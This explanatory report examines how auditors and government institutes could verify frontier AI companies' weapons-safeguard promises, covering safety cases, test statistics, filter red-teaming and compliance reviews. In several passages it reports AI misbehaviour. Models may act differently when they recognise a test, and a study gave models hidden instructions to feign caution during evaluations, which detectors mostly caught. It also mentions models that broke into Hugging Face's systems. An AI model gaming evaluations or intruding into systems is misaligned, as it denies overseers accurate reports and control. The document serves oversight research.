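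*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of whole companies. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months and relies on black-box access and limited internal information. The next level takes months and adds grey-box access, internal documents and interviews with staff from several departments. Only the top two levels are designed to catch a company that deliberately deceives its auditor. They involve years of continuous access, and nobody could yet carry them out when the proposal appeared in January 2026. For now, a checker can hope to find honest mistakes and wishful thinking but would probably miss skilled deception.

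At the end of 2025, most evaluators still had only black-box access, according to Brundage and colleagues. In a few cases, government institutes had also seen models' written reasoning and some internal documents.

### From the promise to a test

Testers have to use safer tasks in place of real weapons, so they must argue that the results also apply to real weapons. A safety case sets out that argument so that other people can challenge it. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

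In November 2024, AISI and the research organisation GovAI published a template for part of an AI safety case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses it to make an "inability argument", meaning an argument that a model is too weak to cause serious harm even without safeguards. The paper's example is hacking, though AISI expects the approach to work in other areas.

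The template starts from the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and breaks this into smaller claims until there is evidence for each one. The developer first lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technically minded non-expert who finds and exploits vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer can concentrate on the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

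It then chooses proxy tasks, in this example capture-the-flag challenges, with one set for finding vulnerabilities and another for exploiting them. To set the pass marks, it needs to know how people at different skill levels perform without the model. Finally, it runs the tests automatically, with some human help, or as an uplift study. The argument succeeds if the model can't raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

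Each step depends on an assumption that the developer has to defend, for example that the list of risk models is complete or that the tasks resemble real attacks. The developer also records "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might fail. For instance, a company eager to release a model has an incentive to pick tasks the model does badly on. Some methods of attack are secret, so only a government could notice that the list of risk models omits them. For entirely new kinds of attack, the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues concede that the harm could happen before anyone responds, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

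In a version for the weapons promise, the attacker would be a novice, and the proxy task might be writing laboratory instructions for experts to grade, as in AISI's study of viral recovery. Failure would be reassuring, because a novice who can't write sound instructions even with the model's help is unlikely to succeed in a laboratory. But AISI found that frontier models already help novices considerably with this task. For a model that does, the inability argument would need support from longer and more realistic studies.

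The AI Security Institute anticipated this problem in its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which warns that confidence in such an argument should fall as test results approach the threshold, because small errors in the tests or the threshold then matter more. Developers of more capable models will also have to argue from their safeguards. The template doesn't quantify how far confidence should fall, since it treats each claim as either true or false. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied a more elaborate method to an inability argument about cyber capabilities and found that confidence was hard to quantify.

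To check the choice of tests, a government body would need the company's risk models, its reasons for choosing each task, and proof that the company set the pass marks before seeing the scores. These are ordinary documents, and an institute that can consult weapons specialists is better placed than most private reviewers to spot omissions in them.

### How hard the testers tried

A model can fail a well-chosen test because its testers did a poor job of drawing out its abilities. According to Goemans and colleagues, how much effort testers should put into this depends on the attacker. They can do less for an argument about novices than for one about government hackers, who may have private data to train the model on. The most demanding standard is to keep improving the prompts, adding tools and training the model on examples until avoidable failures disappear and further work brings little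 improvement.

However, a novice can download a jailbreak or ready-made agent that an expert has published, so testers who try only what a novice would think of typing will underestimate the risk.

The evidence is a record of everything the testers tried and transcripts of the model's attempts. An independent expert can read the transcripts to see why the model failed. An institute can also do its own elicitation. Companies often supply versions of a model with reduced safeguards for this, but it is less clear how often they let an institute train a model further.

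A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. This is one reason *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behavioural tests alone can't prove that a catastrophic capability is absent.

### What a run of failures proves

Even with excellent elicitation, some uncertainty comes from chance. If a model with a true success rate of *p* makes *n* independent attempts at a dangerous task, the probability that it fails every time is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When every attempt fails, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, roughly 3/*n*. The last column of this table shows what a success rate at that bound would mean for an attacker who can try 50 times.

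| Failed attempts in the test | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | Over 99% |
| 300 | About 1% | About 40% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 5% |

A test with few attempts can miss a rare success. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, a test of 30 attempts will record no successes about three times in four. A company's report that "the model never succeeded" therefore means little unless it also gives the number of attempts.

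Real attempts are rarely independent. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks provide less evidence than 300 independent attempts, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again for the same reason. The calculation also covers only the tasks and methods in the test, so it doesn't account for better prompts that someone might invent later.

A few thousand attempts may be practical for automated hacking challenges, but each attempt in an uplift trial takes a person hours or days. If ten people all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. The promise also concerns how much the model helps, so the trial needs a control group. The standard formula gives about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 15%. Anthropic's much smaller trial in 2025 compared average scores, which takes fewer people than comparing success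 rates.

A government body could demand larger trials, but they would take longer and might delay a release by months. It could more easily insist that companies publish the number of attempts and the uncertainty with every result, and state in advance what result would count as crossing the threshold.

### Reading the result against the threshold

If the company decides what "substantially" means after seeing the scores, it can always conclude that the help was real but not substantial. It could prevent this by choosing a number beforehand, as Anthropic did for its 2025 trial. Choosing the number would still take judgement, but outsiders could see whether the company had kept to it.

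A checker would also need the version of the framework that applied on the day of the decision. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to these frameworks, separates rules about when tests must happen and what result crosses a threshold from rules about what the company must do next. This distinction helps because a company could leave its weapons threshold alone while changing "safeguards will be in place" to "we will consider safeguards".

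The remaining evidence is the company's written decision, any objections from its staff, and interviews with the people who made the decision. None of this requires access to the model. It is probably the easiest evidence for a company to provide, although it may be the most embarrassing. Public descriptions of the institutes' agreements mostly concern model testing and include no commitment to show the institutes how executives reached a decision.

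### Whether the safeguards exist and work

A filter might be "in place" on the main product but missing elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can approve a company's best-known system and overlook a riskier one, such as a preview for business partners or an internal tool with wider permissions. Anthropic's weapons classifiers had a gap of this kind for eleven months. The check therefore starts with a request for a complete list of the ways people can reach the model, with records showing that the filter was running on each of them.

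Next, testers have to attack the filters. They can do this as ordinary users, but they will learn more if the company shares the filters' settings and error rates, and more still if they can test the filters separately from the model. The arithmetic for dangerous tasks applies here too. A filter that stops all 300 independent attacks in a test may still let 1% of attacks through. At that rate, an attacker with 50 tries would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

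One answer is far from enough to build a weapon, and a company that bans suspicious users quickly may never allow 50 tries. But a universal jailbreak is much more dangerous than one lucky attempt, so testers should report whether any method worked reliably, as well as how many attacks succeeded.

Both AISI and CAISI have attacked companies' filters before a release, so they already have much of the access this part of the check requires. But they need the final version of the filters, which may not exist until shortly before the launch.

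Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen. To check a company's protection against theft, outsiders would have to inspect its computers and offices, examine who has access, and perhaps try to break in. Companies may understandably hesitate to show a foreign government how they guard their weights. This is a particular obstacle for AISI because most leading developers are American.

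### Whether the public got the tested model

A company may keep training a model after the testers have finished with it. It may also change the model's instructions, tools or filters, or send some users' requests to a different model. Giving testers the full 20 business days can make the released model differ more from the one they tested, since the company has more time to change it before release.

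One solution is to save the tested model's answers and compare them with the public model's. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could work. Two of its four authors are at AISI, which posted the paper on 5 August. The paper adapts a method that psychologists developed for testing people, in which a statistical model estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together.

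In the version they use, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>), where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%.

Suppose *a* is 2, and a model faces one question a unit below its ability and another a unit above it. It has an 88% chance of passing the easy question and a 12% chance of passing the hard one. It will pass only the easy one about 78% of the time, and only the hard one about 1.4% of the time. Both outcomes give a score of one out of two, but an auditor who keeps seeing the second should suspect that something is wrong.

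The researchers fitted this formula to 192 models' answers to 5,255 questions from eight public safety benchmarks. "Ability" here means giving the answers a benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request or answering truthfully. Three traits explained 77% of the variation in ability between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. Some benchmarks reward refusals and others penalise unnecessary ones, so a company can raise an average safety score by making its model refuse more.

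To test whether auditors could catch a model that changes its behaviour during an evaluation, the researchers gave models hidden instructions saying that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models had to be cautious on every question, and others only for one category of harm or after a trigger phrase. Looking for odd patterns caught 90% of the runs with caution limited to one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of the runs with caution on every question, which left few odd patterns. Comparing a model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of the runs with caution on every question. Together, the two checks caught 94–97% of each kind of run.

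The check for odd patterns also flagged 10% of ordinary models. If five models in a hundred were misbehaving, the check would probably catch four or five of them and wrongly flag nine or ten others. An institute should therefore treat a flag as a reason to investigate.

A third check compares individual answers. The researchers collected fresh answers to 500 questions from 16 online services and matched them with stored ones. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models and declined to separate two listings that seemed to be the same model. An institute could do this with any public model if it had saved answers before the release. Those answers would need to come from the exact configuration the company planned to launch, because a version without refusals would respond differently.

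The method also cut the cost of testing by 97–99% on several of the benchmarks, where about ten questions, each chosen based on the model's previous answers, were enough to estimate its score. An institute could therefore repeat the test after every update.

This approach has important limits for checking the weapons promise. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied safety behaviour, not knowledge of biology, although *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applied similar methods to a set of benchmarks that included one on help with biological weapons. Matching answers show that two models behave alike but don't prove that their weights are identical. The researchers also instructed models to be cautious, but a model trained to deceive auditors might be much harder to catch.

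### Use inside the company

Read literally, the promise covers nothing before release. The company could use a dangerous model internally for months without breaking the promise. During that time, an employee or contractor might misuse the model, or a thief might steal it. A government body should first establish whether the company's framework applies its safeguards to internal use.

If it does, the checker needs to know which models exist, who can use them, and what the company's monitors have recorded. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They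 couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host evaluators of this kind. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluators stay continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months, and let the company remove only sensitive information. Serious problems would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government body if nobody else dealt with them.

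This would be a large improvement, but it wouldn't fully cover the weapons promise. The proposal focuses on whether AI agents misbehave inside the company, rather than on people who deliberately ask an unfiltered model for help. Both pilots also involved private groups, and no government institute has publicly reported having the same access.

### Reviews by outside firms

Non-government reviewers can do much of this work. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that companies hire outsiders to check whether they are following their own frameworks. Such a review doesn't assess whether the framework itself is any good. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised compliance reviews, and Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028.

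The reviewer would first turn vague promises into controls it can mark as present or absent. For the weapons promise, one control might require a named employee to confirm before launch that the filter covers every route to the model. Another might require the company to record its pass marks before testing begins. Such controls make a breach easier to spot, but they take work to draw up, and rigid ones may not suit the next model.

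Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of such a review. In the simplest, a large accounting firm reads public statements, organisation charts and board minutes, and the company announces only that a review took place. This would confirm that someone was responsible for the filters, but not that the filters were running. A more ambitious version takes place every year and adds internal procedures, staff interviews and a second firm that specialises in testing AI. The most thorough version also includes an examination of the technical systems and a published summary.

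One reason to combine firms is that their expertise differs. The big accounting firms have long experience with compliance work and handling secrets but know little about frontier AI. Specialists such as METR know the models well but, according to the researchers, had never done a compliance review.

Companies mainly object that a reviewer who learns how they protect their model weights could leak that information or lose it to a hacker. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest secure reading rooms, background checks and a log of every file a reviewer opens. Banks and cloud providers already let outsiders review their security, so the risk seems manageable, though stolen model weights could do more damage than most stolen bank records.

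Reviews also cost money and staff time. The proposal gives no price, but it notes that some costs are the same for every company, so reviews may be too expensive for smaller developers. A company can save money by appointing one person to deal with the reviewers and doing its own check first.

Independence is harder to arrange, because the company pays the reviewer and can hire a different one next year. Employees may also withhold information because they fear retaliation or stand to gain financially from a launch, and lawyers may worry that a written record of a known danger would help someone sue. Private interviews and whistleblower protections would help with some of these problems.

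An argument for having government institutes do the audits is that they don't depend on fees. Brundage and colleagues would still leave most audits to private firms, because governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists and to adapt as quickly as the industry. They also think it unwise to concentrate oversight of AI in a single institution. Under their proposal, governments would set minimum standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones. AISI's record shows that a government can build expertise, but testing models is a smaller job than auditing whole companies.

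An annual review also fits this promise badly, since the safeguards must be ready before release. If a filter was missing at launch, the reviewer might not find out for almost a year. Homewood and colleagues also consider reviews triggered by particular events, and rules that delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas. For a review to protect anyone from this failure, the company would have to order it before the launch and agree to wait for the result.
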